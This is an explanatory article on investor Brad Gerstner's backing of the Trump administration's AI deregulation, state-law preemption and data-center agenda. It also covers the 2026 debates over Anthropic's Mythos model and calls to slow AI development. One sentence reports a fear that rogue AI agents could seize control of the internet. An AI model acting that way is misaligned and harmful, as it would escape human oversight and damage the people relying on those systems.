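# Brad Gerstner's support for the Trump administration's federal AI policy

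## Who Brad Gerstner is and what the administration's AI policy contained

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor, the founder and chief executive of Altimeter Capital and co-host of BG2, a podcast on technology, markets and policy. In 2025 he publicly backed the artificial intelligence policy of President Donald Trump's second administration. That policy took shape between January and December of that year, as Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, the Commerce Department announced the end of a Biden rule on chip exports, the White House published a national AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Gerstner's best-known work with the White House was on a program of investment accounts for children rather than on AI.

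### Altimeter, BG2 and Invest America

Before becoming an investor, Gerstner practiced securities law and, in the mid-1990s, served as Indiana's deputy secretary of state. According to Mirror Indy, an Indianapolis news site, he had worked on and off during college for Senator Richard Lugar, who later asked whether he was interested in the state job. He spent about three years overhauling the department's business division. Sue Anne Gilroy, then the secretary of state, recalled that the office was more than 20 days behind in opening its mail from businesses when he arrived.

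After Harvard Business School, Gerstner joined the venture capital firm General Catalyst as a founding principal, worked at several travel startups and ran a portfolio at the investment firm PAR Capital. He started Altimeter in 2008, during the financial crisis, with less than $3 million from friends and family. By September 2024 it managed about $6.75 billion. The firm trades shares of listed technology companies and invests in private ones. According to a biography from the Milken Institute, a California think tank, its large, long-term positions include Google, Facebook, OpenAI and Nvidia. Federal AI policy could greatly affect OpenAI and Nvidia, and therefore their investors.

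Gerstner has a history of public campaigns. In 2016 he pressed United Airlines' parent company to change its board, which it eventually did. In October 2022 he wrote an open letter asking Meta to cut staff spending by 20% and limit spending on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project, to $5 billion a year. Meta laid off more than 11,000 people a few weeks later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the letter contributed much to the decision.

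Gerstner and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley host BG2, a podcast that comes out about every two weeks. Many of his statements on AI policy come from the show, and the fullest is from a September 2025 conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Gerstner also often fills in on *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors that has a large political following.

Invest America was his campaign to give every American child an investment account at birth, with $1,000 of government money in a stock index fund. The Milken Institute's biography credits him as the author of the legislation, but at the institute's 2026 conference he said that "Ted" (Senator Ted Cruz of Texas) had led the drafting in the Senate and that two economists had laid the intellectual groundwork (Milken Institute, 2026). By his account, the turning point was a meeting in May 2025 at which Trump heard the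 idea and answered, "This is the whole meaning of my presidency."

The proposal soon went into the administration's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and the accounts took the president's name. On June 9, 2025, Trump held a White House roundtable to promote them. He called the accounts "one of the most exciting parts" of the bill, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks at an "Invest in America" Roundtable Discussion* (2025). The White House's *Invest America, Robinhood, & Uber CEOs Support President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill* records that Gerstner attended as chief executive of Invest America, alongside the heads of Uber and the brokerage Robinhood. Several executives at the event promised to match contributions for their own employees.

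Promoting the accounts that day, Gerstner estimated that $1,000 at birth, with $750 added every year, would grow to $50,000 by age 18, $175,000 by 30 and $1 million by 50, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump champions $1,000 'Trump accounts' for children during roundtable with CEOs*. "It makes America an ownership society again," he said. Reaching $50,000 by age 18 would require a return of between 11 and 12 percent a year, somewhat higher than the roughly 10 percent that American stocks have averaged over the long run before inflation.

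Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025. Unless Congress extends it, the government's $1,000 goes only to children born from 2025 through 2028, which is narrower than the campaign's "every newborn." Gerstner has continued to promote the program, and in July 2026 he predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments by July 2027, according to *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B* (Bennett, 2026). By the end of November, contributions from friends and family had passed $1 billion, and SpaceX and Elon Musk had said they would give two shares of SpaceX stock to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). Contributions from relatives are only one part of what Gerstner forecast.

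Gerstner's work on Trump Accounts has no direct bearing on AI, but it explains how he came to be on good terms with the White House by the summer of 2025. He had taken the idea to the president, stood beside him to sell it, and seen it become law 19 days before the AI Action Plan came out. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) places him in a network of *All-In* investors whose ideas and people feed into the administration. It credits him with helping to conceive and promote Trump Accounts, but not with a role in the AI measures.

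### David Sacks, the AI czar

David Sacks did contribute to them. Sacks is a venture capitalist, a co-host of *All-In* and a former chief operating officer of PayPal. He is also a close friend of Musk, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. On December 5, 2024, Trump picked him for a new position, White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, which almost everyone shortened to "czar". Trump wrote in the announcement that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in both fields (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

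Basu summarizes the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, clearing away regulation, and treating China, rather than any catastrophe AI itself might cause, as the main threat. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley investor turned White House adviser, as key architects. Three officials signed the AI Action Plan: Sacks; Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser; and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At the CSIS event *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, the host introduced Kratsios as "one of the key forces" behind the plan. It is therefore fair to call Sacks a lead author of the plan, but not its sole author.

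Sacks worked as a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days of service in any 365, which let him stay in venture capital. His firm, Craft Ventures, had stakes in the defense contractor Anduril, the AI coding company Replit and the crypto platform BitGo, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a hostile profile by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. In a letter of September 17, 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that the White House had waived ethics restrictions so that he could keep investments in the industries he oversaw. The office also asked how many days he had served and whether he had already exceeded the limit.

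The limit is also the official reason he left. In March 2026 Trump made him co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. Trump had set up the council by Executive Order 14177 in January 2025 (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026), but he didn't appoint its first members until March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026).

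Early reports disagreed about whether Sacks would remain czar. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, a senior adviser to the president said that he would hold both roles. The same week, The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that he was out as czar. Sacks had first indicated this on Bloomberg Television, and an administration official confirmed it. He had used up his allotted 130 days, which he had not served consecutively. Later reporting supports the second account. Axios wrote in June that he had left earlier in the year and stepped back from day-to-day work.

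He kept much of his influence. In September 2026, Basu described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president, and reported that he had given his blessing to a midterm election operation of more than $100 million supporting Trump's AI agenda. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found from company filings in Utah that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft Ventures.

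For some months nobody held the title of AI czar. On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to Trump and the chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Duster (2026) calls Clayton the AI czar in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Sacks was the AI czar in 2025, when Gerstner gave his support.

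### The measures

The administration's first action on AI was to revoke Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, Trump's first day back in office. Biden had signed the order, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Under it, companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, beyond any model publicly known at the time, had to tell the government what they were building and share their safety test results. Biden also directed federal agencies to write standards and guidance on topics from biological risk to discrimination.

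Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. It set a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, directed officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan. The Information describes an Oval Office signing that fits this order. When Trump asked Sacks whether it would take the country to the forefront, Sacks replied, "Absolutely. We got to win."

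On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Companies would have had to start complying on May 15. The department told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement.

The AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. It lists more than 90 federal actions under three headings, which the plan calls pillars:

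- Accelerating innovation. This pillar covers the removal of regulations that hold back AI, and support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- Building American AI infrastructure. Here the plan takes up permits for data centers and chip factories, the electricity grid, and the training of workers such as electricians.
- Leading in international diplomacy and security. The government is to help sell American AI to allies while enforcing chip export controls against rivals more tightly. It is also to test the most capable models for national security risks, so the plan was not deregulation from end to end.

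Most of the 90-odd items are recommendations to agencies and have no legal force. On the same day, Trump signed three executive orders, which do bind agencies. One speeds up federal permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them. Another has the Commerce Department set up a program to export the "American AI stack", a package of chips, models, software and data centers. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, bars federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

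The last big measure of the year was an order on state AI laws, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force to sue over such laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and it threatened states on that list with the loss of some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Fox Business therefore overstates the order when it summarizes it as preempting state rules. The order reflected this limit by calling for a draft of federal legislation, which was to exempt some subjects, including child safety. The White House published its proposed national framework in March 2026, and Sacks said Congress could pass a bipartisan bill within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees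 Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

The 2025 agenda ran into its first serious trouble in May 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing frontier models before their release. Basu reports that the plan was for a 90-day review, and that Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic. Axios said these amounted to a licensing regime that could extend to other labs, and The Information wrote that the original program had been "upended".

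Before any of that, Gerstner argued for the program as it stood in 2025. He wanted fewer rules on AI, faster construction of power supply and data centers, and wider sales of American chips abroad.

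## His case against new rules on AI

Gerstner's objection to AI rules comes from a view of government that he formed long before anyone proposed regulating AI. He described it in a late 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a free-market think tank at Stanford University. In the late 1970s, his father started an auto-parts company in a small Indiana town to rehire men laid off by a large corporation. The company eventually closed. Gerstner mentioned cheap Japanese cars among the causes, but he remembers high taxes and interest rates as "the thing that took my dad down". Reading the economist Milton Friedman then persuaded him that government tends to distort incentives and cause unintended harm.

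Gerstner said the world had no economic growth for 2,000 years until 1776, when the United States was founded and Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. In his view, government creates the conditions for growth, and people produce it when they can keep what they earn. As a counterexample, he said Europe had chosen more government over the past 20 years and "we have left Europe in the dust."

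The coincidence of dates is weak evidence, because modern growth began in Britain's factories and the American economy kept growing through the twentieth century while federal regulation of medicines, aircraft and banks spread. The comparison with Europe is also weak evidence. In the same interview, Gerstner blamed part of Europe's poor record on a shared currency without a shared budget, which is unrelated to technology rules. The European Union's AI Act only came into force in August 2024, too late to explain two decades of slower growth.

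Gerstner accepts some government intervention. He told Hoover that dependence on Taiwan for about 90% of advanced chips was a real security problem, and that tax breaks to bring the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to Arizona might be worthwhile. He objected to the government "picking winners and losers", above all to propping up Intel. That leaves some room for AI rules where national security is at stake, and national security was the administration's own reason for changing course in 2026.

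### A moratorium on state laws

On January 23, 2025, three days after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, BG2 released an episode with chapters on the order and on coordinating AI legislation. Gerstner discussed both subjects, but the chapter titles don't show what he thought of either.

He spoke most clearly about regulation nine months later, in BG2Pod's *AI Bubble, Stablecoin Boom, and Runnin' Down a Dream* (2025). The transcript has no speaker labels, but Gerstner is recognizably the one addressing "Bill". He attacked two state laws, the Colorado AI Act and California's SB 243, which had been signed that morning. The Colorado law deals with discrimination by algorithms and names 12 protected classes. He said it would make a chatbot's developer liable if someone used its answers to discriminate. The California law requires safety protocols for companion chatbots and lets consumers sue. He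 said it covered "any emotional harm that comes out of a chatbot".

Both descriptions are too broad. The Colorado act, as signed in 2024, was aimed at systems that help make decisions about things like jobs, housing and loans, and it largely left out general chatbots whose terms of use forbid discriminatory content. SB 243 allows suits only by people injured by a violation of its requirements, not by everyone a chatbot has upset.

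Gerstner proposed "a moratorium on all state laws" on AI until the federal government had time to act. If states went ahead anyway, he wondered whether OpenAI or another company should consider blocking their residents. He said the question was who should regulate AI, not whether to regulate it, and that Congress and the administration could write a national law "to the extent it needs to be written". He thought existing civil rights, housing and disability laws already dealt with discrimination. He also opposes a moratorium on data centers.

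Gerstner saw good momentum in Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Gurley hoped for it too, but didn't know whether it was already too late or what it would take to pass. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the One Big Beautiful Bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In a July 2025 speech, Trump asked for a single federal standard with "smart" and "brilliant" rules, and his December order pursued preemption with weaker tools than the House moratorium. A former official who was in the audience for the speech wrote afterwards, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *be it enacted*, that he had grown more doubtful about the politics of preemption since leaving government. The prospects have worsened since then. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects a federal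 law that sets minimum rules and lets states add to them, rather than one that preempts state rules.

### Whether rules slow innovation

Gerstner and Gurley argued plausibly that state rules could slow companies down, because fifty legislatures would write different requirements, nobody would be sure how to comply, and lawsuits would settle what the statutes left vague. Gerstner had told Hoover about a comparable effect. Heavy regulation of public companies, he said, led firms to stay private for longer, so small investors missed the early growth of companies like Uber. He wanted to change this even though Altimeter invests in private companies and could gain from it.

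This is a good argument for having one set of rules, but not for having none. A moratorium that lasts until Congress acts could last for years, and during that time the choice would be between state rules and no AI-specific rules. The cost also depends heavily on what a rule requires. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Those tests depend on the companies' cooperation, so they are little guide to what a mandatory license would cost.

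Gerstner has also praised Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay releasing Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic gave early access to about 40 organizations, among them Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and JPMorgan, under a program called Project Glasswing. By Gerstner's account, they would spend 100 days finding and fixing flaws before hackers could exploit them. Gerstner, an investor in Anthropic, said as a guest on *All-In* that the company deserved "a ton of credit" and that "they didn't need government to hold their hand on this," according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026).

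The government review that the White House considered a month later would have taken 90 days, slightly less than Glasswing, so the length of the delay doesn't distinguish the plan Gerstner praised from the one that Sacks and industry leaders fought. But Glasswing covered only one model, Mythos, which its partners could use in the meantime, whereas a standing review could delay every new frontier model. The larger difference is who decides, and Gerstner said in April that the industry and market forces, "in coordination with the government", could be trusted to do so.

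### Whether rules protect incumbents

Gerstner has long talked about regulatory capture. He told Hoover that he and Gurley "resolutely agree" about it, and traced the idea to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On BG2 he applied the idea to AI, arguing that state laws are "way worse for little tech" because small companies can't afford large teams of lawyers.

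In a post on July 19, 2026, Gerstner agreed with Sacks that America needs open-weight models to compete with the closed frontier labs, and called regulatory capture bad "in all forms". Safety rules could favor the closed labs without mentioning open models. A closed lab runs its model on its own servers, so it can monitor users, block some of them or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this. A license that required such controls would effectively outlaw open-weight releases.

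His financial interests don't easily explain the post. Altimeter has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed and would face more competition. It also holds Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both open and closed models.

The capture argument drew its strongest support from events in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver, because American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production.

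Sacks replied that the labs were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he accused them of wanting the waiver "so you can form a cartel" and argued that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. In November, Amodei's second essay proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", using Gerstner's own term.

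Some people who aren't allies of the administration share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But his conclusion was nearly the opposite of Gerstner's. He argued that if the labs' motives are mixed, they shouldn't be left to police themselves, and public rules have to change what the market rewards.

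Legislatures can also exempt small firms. Biden's reporting requirement applied only to the largest models, so it would not have affected an ordinary startup. The little-tech argument is therefore fairly strong against a law like Colorado's, which covered many businesses, and much weaker against rules for a handful of frontier labs. The worry about open-weight models remains, but its strength depends on how a rule is worded.

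The absence of rules doesn't prevent favoritism either. The government lifted its June export controls on Anthropic within weeks, while some restriction on a new OpenAI model stayed in place. Evans (2026) called the process a mess "with no due process or repeatability" and concluded that access to the best American models depended on whoever had the upper hand in the White House that week. That favors companies and investors with good connections there. If all forms of capture are bad, this one should count too. Glasswing had a milder version of the same problem, since a private company chose who got access first, and several of the best-known companies on its list were among the largest in the world.

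### Whether slower innovation helps China

Gerstner's case draws much of its urgency from competition with China. On BG2 he worried that state laws would "hamper us in the race to stay in the lead in global AI", and he quoted back to Gurley a remark that engineers run China while lawyers run America. Gurley replied that there was "zero chance" that 50 sets of rules wouldn't slow American companies competing with foreign rivals that faced none.

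The link is weaker than that, because Colorado's law protects people in Colorado and doesn't govern what OpenAI sells in Brazil. It would also apply to a Chinese company doing business in Colorado, just as it would to an American one. Compliance at home still takes money and engineers' time, but the loss abroad is indirect, and neither host tried to estimate it.

Rules that delay the release of frontier models are a more serious test. On the April *All-In* episode, Sacks put Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K2 about six months behind. With a lead of that size, American companies could lose customers during a 90-day wait before each release, and there would be less time in which only American models had a given ability. But a lab can continue its research while officials test a finished model, so a 90-day review wouldn't set that research back by 90 days. Limits on training, or on using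 AI to build the next AI, would reduce the lead more directly.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes even a voluntary slowdown in AI development. Speaking at a San Francisco conference the same day as Amodei, he advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Amodei wants to protect the lead partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would hurt Nvidia's sales. Parekh wrote that the two have disagreed about China and open-weight models all year.

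The short Chinese lag also creates a problem for Gerstner that has little to do with regulation. Holding back Mythos was useful because nobody else could yet offer the same abilities. Once an open-weight model matches them, no company can withhold them from hackers. Gerstner praised holding Mythos back in April, but in July he called for stronger open-weight competition, and the more that competition succeeds, the sooner the protection ends. On *All-In*, Sacks treated the six months as a deadline for companies to patch their software. That may work for software bugs, but it is harder to see what would serve as a patch against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

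### What he has said about severe risk

The Mythos discussion is the closest Gerstner is known to have come to giving a view on catastrophic AI risk. He took the danger more seriously than another panelist, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who called Anthropic's warnings "mostly theater" and compared them with OpenAI's caution over its small GPT-2 model in 2019. Gerstner said that Mythos and a forthcoming OpenAI model were the beginning of what he would call artificial general intelligence and were "too smart to be released immediately". But the harms he described were stolen credit card details and exposed browsing histories. In September, Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported a much larger fear, that rogue AI agents could seize control of the internet. Gerstner is not known to have commented on that kind of danger.

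Gerstner expected other labs to follow Anthropic because caution served "the best long-term interest of the company and the industry". This is reasonable where a failure would mainly hurt a lab's own customers and reputation, but much less convincing where strangers would bear most of the damage or where a lab that is behind has a lot to gain by not waiting. Amodei, whose restraint was Gerstner's main example, wrote that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also argued that self-regulation is not enough to make labs' decisions serve the public interest.

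Sacks's alternative, product liability, would at least make a lab pay for some of the harm it causes. Europe is taking a similar approach. From December 9, 2026, its law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. But liability works through lawsuits, and Gerstner objected to both state laws because they exposed AI companies to more liability. A company also can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe if that cost exceeds what it owns.

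For a while, the administration doubted that the labs' own judgment was enough. In May 2026 Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models which might create vulnerabilities should be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman observed that this was close to the Biden policies that Trump's team had opposed when it took office. The White House then softened its position. By late July it was finalizing a voluntary safety framework for frontier labs, according to The Information's *Trump Admin Nears AI Rules Framework, Microsoft’s Mythos Alternative* (2026), and a voluntary accord followed on September 29.

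A voluntary accord is close to the approach Gerstner praised in April, in which labs take precautions in contact with officials without being required to by law. But he has no known public response to the accord, the May proposals or Amodei's call to slow down. His investments don't indicate his position either, since Altimeter has backed Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives want a slower pace, and Nvidia, whose chief executive does not.

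## His case for building faster

Gerstner's views on energy and construction are much easier to establish than his views on AI safety. The main source is his conversation with Jensen Huang, which BG2 released on September 26, 2025, and The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Gerstner told Huang that his meetings with kings and presidents would be hard to believe unless their governments thought AI was as important "as maybe we did nuclear in the 1940s." He said that the United States had no government-funded Manhattan Project for AI, but that Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Google were funding one themselves.

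He came back to the analogy when the conversation turned to Washington. He said "our good friend David Sacks" was "doing a heck of a job" and that Trump "understands how existential this is." He also praised Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for being pro-energy, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for wanting to remove regulations. He recalled that a couple of years earlier people had worried that China was building 100 nuclear reactors, and said that now that America was building too, everybody called it a glut. The transcript attributes this last remark to Huang, but it leads into a question about Huang's relationship with Trump, so the speaker must be Gerstner.

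Gerstner argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, that computing power depends on electricity and permission to build, and that both depend on government. By this reasoning, officials who remove barriers are carrying out national strategy, even if private companies pay for the buildings.

Gerstner believed much of this before Trump returned to office. In September 2024, soon after a BG2 episode at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, he called nuclear power a matter of national security because "it's the prerequisite to all of AI," according to CEOInterviews' transcript of *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC* (2024).

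Some of Gerstner's evidence came from Huang, who said that the number of people using AI was growing exponentially, and so was the computing needed for each answer, because newer models reason before they reply. A one-gigawatt data center holds 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's chips, and its power supply limits how much its owner can earn.

But electricity alone isn't enough. China added the equivalent of 40% of the American grid in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's pro-building opinion piece *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*. Much of that was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity, but it is still far more than America added. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" in AI, in a clip that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played. China has plenty of power but not enough advanced chips. American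 companies can buy the chips, so power more often limits them.

### A Manhattan Project without the government

The original Manhattan Project was far from limited government. The Army ran it from 1942, took land from the families living on it, and spent about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. It put its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could supply the electricity. In a July 2025 thread, Sacks (2025) instead likened Trump's declaration of an AI race to President Kennedy's declaration of the space race, which was also a government program.

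Gerstner, an admirer of Milton Friedman, calls for the urgency of the 1940s, but with shareholders paying instead of the government. That makes the analogy consistent with his politics, since companies risk their own money and the government's job is mostly to stop blocking them.

Gerstner used his claim that AI is existential only to argue for building quickly. If AI is that important, the government also has a reason to supervise what the companies build. Governments usually take more control of things on which national survival depends. In the 1940s, DuPont built the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors, but the government decided what to do with the plutonium.

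The administration hasn't kept to his division of labor either, though faster permits fit his principles. Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes the AI Action Plan's infrastructure pillar as designed partly to "derisk private investment." Trump's July 2025 order on data center permits told the Commerce Department to offer financial support to large projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. In August the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a company Gerstner had told the Hoover Institution the government shouldn't prop up. Starting in May 2025, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running even though its owner had planned to close it.

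### What Washington can speed up

The infrastructure pillar closely matches Gerstner's argument. It recommends wider exclusions for data centers under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects they approve. Marshall (2025) reported in *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* that these exclusions would cover activities that don't normally have a significant effect. Certrec's *White House Unveils AI Plan to Fast-Track Data Centers, Power Projects* lists other recommendations to simplify permits under the clean air and water laws, open federal land to data centers and bring them into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits for large projects. S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025) reports that the plan also supports nuclear and advanced geothermal power.

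No public reaction from Gerstner to the plan in July 2025 has come to light. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) named many of the hosts and guests at the launch, which *All-In* co-hosted, but not him. The White House's list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), includes the policy institute of General Catalyst, his old firm, but not Altimeter. In September he praised the people in charge and their general direction, which isn't an endorsement of each item in the plan.

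The plan's main weakness is that the federal government doesn't control most of what delays data centers. A company building on private land often needs no major federal permit, so exclusions from federal environmental review save it little time. It does need local zoning approval and a grid connection, which depend largely on counties, state regulators and utilities. According to Semafor, John Miller, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, wrote that the plan had no new recommendations to relieve the main near-term power constraints, partly because many of them are state and local matters. E&E News also reported in *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* that it was unclear whether the plan would provide enough power over the next decade.

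Gerstner's choice of Abbott was a good one, since a governor can do more than a cabinet secretary about some of these delays. But Abbott has also added rules. In June 2025 he signed a law that lets the Texas grid operator cut power to new data centers of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency and makes their developers pay more of the cost of connecting. Texas remained one of the most popular places to build, which suggests that developers care more about getting power soon than about avoiding rules.

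Federal officials matter most for nuclear power, because no reactor can operate without a federal license. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. But the most recent large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about 15 years from the start of site work and cost more than $30 billion, and licensing caused only part of the delay. Reopening closed plants such as Three Mile Island is quicker, but there are very few. The figure of 100 Chinese reactors was too high unless it included planned ones, since China had about 30 under construction in 2025.

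Calling the administration pro-energy is only partly right. It strongly favors gas, coal and nuclear power, but it has obstructed wind and solar, which are often the fastest to build. On the day the AI Action Plan came out, the government canceled a loan guarantee of nearly $5 billion for the Grain Belt Express, a transmission line meant to carry power east from Kansas. A month later, Burgum's department stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was 80% complete. A judge let construction resume four days before BG2 released the Huang episode. The tax law that created Trump Accounts also ended federal tax credits for new wind and solar projects years early.

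A speaker in the conversation asked listeners to imagine an administration that wasn't pro-energy. The transcript attributes the line to Gerstner, though its speaker labels are unreliable there. Biden restricted some oil and gas projects, but he also signed a January 2025 order to build AI data centers on federal land, and Trump's permitting order later replaced it. In 2024 Gerstner himself observed "good bipartisan support" for nuclear power. The two administrations differed more over which kinds of power to use for AI infrastructure and how much environmental review to require than over whether to build it.

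### Who pays if the power or the demand falls short

Residents near a new data center can face noise, heavy water use and new power lines, and people much farther away may pay higher electricity bills. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that under the plan ordinary Americans would "see their electricity bills rise to subsidize discounted power" for data centers, according to Dayton Daily News' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025).

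There is good evidence in some places that data centers raise electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for peak demand, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. That works while there is spare capacity, and PJM had little left.

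Trump answered that "every company will be given the right to build their own power plant," as PBS's *Trump reveals AI action plan shaped by his tech supporters* quotes him. This would protect other customers if the companies paid for the plants and any extra transmission lines. But companies wouldn't have to build plants, and gas turbine manufacturers already had orders for years ahead.

Gerstner has paid more attention to the risk of building too much. He told Huang that AI revenue might be $100 billion in 2026, excluding Meta and older recommendation systems, and that skeptics thought it had to reach at least $1 trillion by 2030. He also compared the tech companies' spending to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has to keep spending because its rivals do. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, called them "very happy prisoners" and said the chance of a glut was "extremely low" until the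 world's computers had switched to AI chips.

A few weeks later Gerstner asked Sam Altman how OpenAI, with $13 billion in revenue, could afford $1.4 trillion in commitments. Altman answered testily that revenue was higher than that and growing steeply, according to WordSpike's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout* (2025). By mid-2026 BG2 was comparing $1.5 trillion of AI spending with $300 billion in revenue, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*. Data centers earn money over several years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to cover their full cost. But their chips lose value quickly, so the revenue can't take too long to arrive.

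Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, expects AI companies to end up like airlines, with "small margins, intense competition, high expenses" and a dependence on other firms' hardware. If their losses spread to banks and pension funds, he told Fortune (2026), governments might have to bail them out. OpenAI had already suggested a government backstop for data center loans and then backed away from it. Gerstner's private Manhattan Project requires that there be no federal bailout for AI. Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be none, but that promise would be harder to keep in a crash.

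### The warning about a moratorium

In 2026 some politicians wanted a moratorium on new data centers. Gerstner warned that this would quickly cause a recession, put many people out of work and "cede the entire global game to China," according to the CEOInterviews profile *Brad Gerstner on AI competition*. The profile doesn't identify the interview, but it draws on his appearances from late May and describes the July 4 launch of the Trump Accounts app as upcoming, so he probably gave the warning in the spring or early summer. In May he also argued on TBPN, a live tech talk show, that America must keep investing in data centers to stay ahead of China.

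The recession claim has some support. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank said that AI investment was keeping the United States out of recession, as Fortune (2025) reported. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. But he added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference. A sudden national halt would be worse than never having had the boom, because construction workers would lose their jobs long before other industries expanded. Gerstner's prediction is plausible for a national moratorium, though far from certain.

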